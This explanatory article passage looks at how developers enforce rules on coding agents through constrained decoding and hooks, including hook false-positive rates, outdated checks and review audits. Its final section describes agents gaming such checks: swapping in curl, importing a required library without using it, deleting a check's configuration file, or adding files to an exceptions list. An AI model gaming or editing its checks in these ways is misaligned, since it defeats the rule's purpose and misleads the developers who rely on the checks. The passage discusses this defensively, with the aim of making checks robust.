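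Li and colleagues tested this on functions from an old version of TensorFlow, another machine learning library. Depending on the model, AdapTrack was up to 4.6 times as accurate as ordinary constrained decoding on artificial prompts and up to 1.39 times as accurate on code from real projects. On two general programming benchmarks, the largest relative gains were 7.84% and 6.42%, so the problem seems to matter most when a forbidden name and a valid one start the same way.

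The httpx rule could have the same problem. Because an add-on library is named `requests_toolbelt`, a constraint that forbids only `requests` can't reject the name until the model has written all eight letters, and by then the add-on might be one of the few valid ways to continue. Even a perfect ban on `requests` doesn't require httpx. If the model would otherwise choose httpx 5% of the time and urllib 5% of the time, with `requests` making up the rest, half of the new scripts would use urllib. The developer would have to allow only httpx, and the model would still need to know how to use it.

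*TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) extends the idea to rules that a program can't check one token at a time. It keeps several partial programs as branches of a tree, abandons any branch that breaks a constraint and continues with the others. The constraints can cover style, syntax or whether the code runs. TreeCoder improved accuracy on Python, SQL and Rust tasks for small open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Princis and colleagues measured whether the programs were correct, but not whether the models kept to a user's preferences over a session.

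Both methods need control over how the model selects tokens. Developers have this control when they run an open model themselves, but companies that host the leading models offer it only in limited forms. For most users of coding agents, a hook is the closest practical alternative. It can reject a whole file and let the model start again, so the model also never gets stuck halfway through a name.

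### Rules that a program can't judge

Many instructions have no clear pass or fail. *Functional Scars*, Del Puerto's software for turning corrections into hooks, advises against making a hook for four kinds of rule:

- A matter of taste, such as tabs or spaces, which belongs in a linter or editor setting.
- A rule that depends on degree, such as "use async when it makes sense".
- A mistake that has happened only once.
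- Anything a program can't test with a definite yes or no.

Anthropic's hooks can also use a language model to make the decision, which brings back the problem of unreliable judges. *ContextCov* sensibly lets the model's judgements produce warnings but never block an action.

Other rules are definite but don't show up in the text of a command or a file. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) gives two examples: what a function returns when a key is missing, and whether an index counts from zero. Searching for text patterns won't settle either one, so a program has to run the function on a case where the two choices give different answers. The download script's handling of redirects also has to be tested by running it. A useful test would start a small local server that answers with a redirect, run the script and check that the saved file contains the archive.

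### The claim that 92% of blocked commands were harmless

A check can also apply a rule correctly and still block something useful. Pipeline Mag reports that 92% of the commands blocked by one user's hook would have run correctly. The figure comes from Del Puerto's HackerNoon article. Pipeline Mag's article is labelled as AI-generated, and its summary applies the figure to blocking hooks in general, although the body ties it to that single hook.

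That hook stopped the agent from writing Python files through shell commands, which can damage the code if the shell misreads its quotation marks. Across 102,298 shell commands, the share that wrote Python files this way fell from 6.7% before the hook to 0.8% after it, and the errors they caused fell from 47 to none. But Del Puerto estimated that the hook had prevented only four to six errors in 24 days. These are one person's logs with no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

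A hook may still be worthwhile even if most of the commands it blocks are harmless. If 8% of blocks prevent an error, the hook saves time when the average error would take up more than 12.5 times as much time as a block (1 ÷ 0.08). If the agent needs 30 seconds to write the file another way, the average error would have to take up more than about six minutes. That is plausible for a broken script that someone has to debug, but not for one that fails immediately and the agent repairs by itself.

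The 92% figure also doesn't apply to a rule such as the one about httpx. Whether a blocked action would have worked is a useful measure only if the rule exists to prevent errors, and this rule exists to keep the project to one library. Nearly every script that imports the requests library would run correctly, so almost all blocks would count as unnecessary by that measure, even though the developer wants every one of them.

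In the logs, the total number of attempts to use the forbidden method fell, but the share of sessions with at least one attempt did not. The most likely explanation is that the agent's first choice stayed the same, and the error message then made it less likely to try that method again in the same session. If so, a new session would start from the old default again.

### Checks that are wrong or out of date

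Checks can also raise false alarms when the agent hasn't broken the rule. A hook that searches shell commands for `pip install requests` would block an agent from using the shell to write a note telling colleagues not to run that command. Every alarm raised by Dhuri's automatic checkers was false. An agent that receives a false alarm may damage correct code to make the check pass, and a developer who sees too many will probably turn the check off.

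Checks need regular review to find out how often they are wrong. *A month of functional scars* (Del Puerto, 2026) describes an audit of 3,838 logged occasions on which a hook might have applied, none of which had been reviewed for a month. A mixture of fixed rules and a language model judged 61% of them to be false positives and 19% to be real, and left 20% undecided. A separate logging program recorded these candidates, so the 61% is not the share of blocks that were wrong. The audit also found that one hook, which supplied old notes on related topics, accounted for half of the 934 times any hook had acted. The word "close" in a request to "close the session" could trigger it.

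An outdated check can do more harm than an outdated instruction. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents given an old file location usually tried it, failed and found the right one. If a hook had allowed only the old location, they couldn't have recovered. Similarly, if the weather project later adopted a library that works only with requests, the httpx check could block the agent from using it until the developer noticed that the rule no longer made sense and changed the check.

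### Passing the check without following the rule

An agent can pass a check without following the constraint behind it. The download script could run the command-line program curl instead of importing a library. It could also import httpx, leave it unused and fetch the archive with urllib. A check that bans the requests library would pass both versions, and one that only looks for `import httpx` would pass the second. Dente and colleagues' check for a required database library had much the same weakness.

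An agent can do this without deliberately evading the constraint. If it learns from the error message only that the requests library is forbidden, curl is a reasonable replacement. A message that includes the purpose, such as "use httpx for all downloads so that the project has one way of making web requests", rules out more of the wrong repairs. A test can go further by replacing httpx's network connection with a fake one and confirming that the script's request arrives there.

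An agent may also change the check itself. Gillen notes that an import check won't stop an agent with shell access from deleting the check's configuration file. An agent could also add the download script to a list of exceptions to make a failing check pass, and a busy reviewer might miss that among hundreds of changed lines. It is safest to run the merge check with a configuration that the agent can't edit, and to require a person's approval for any change to it.
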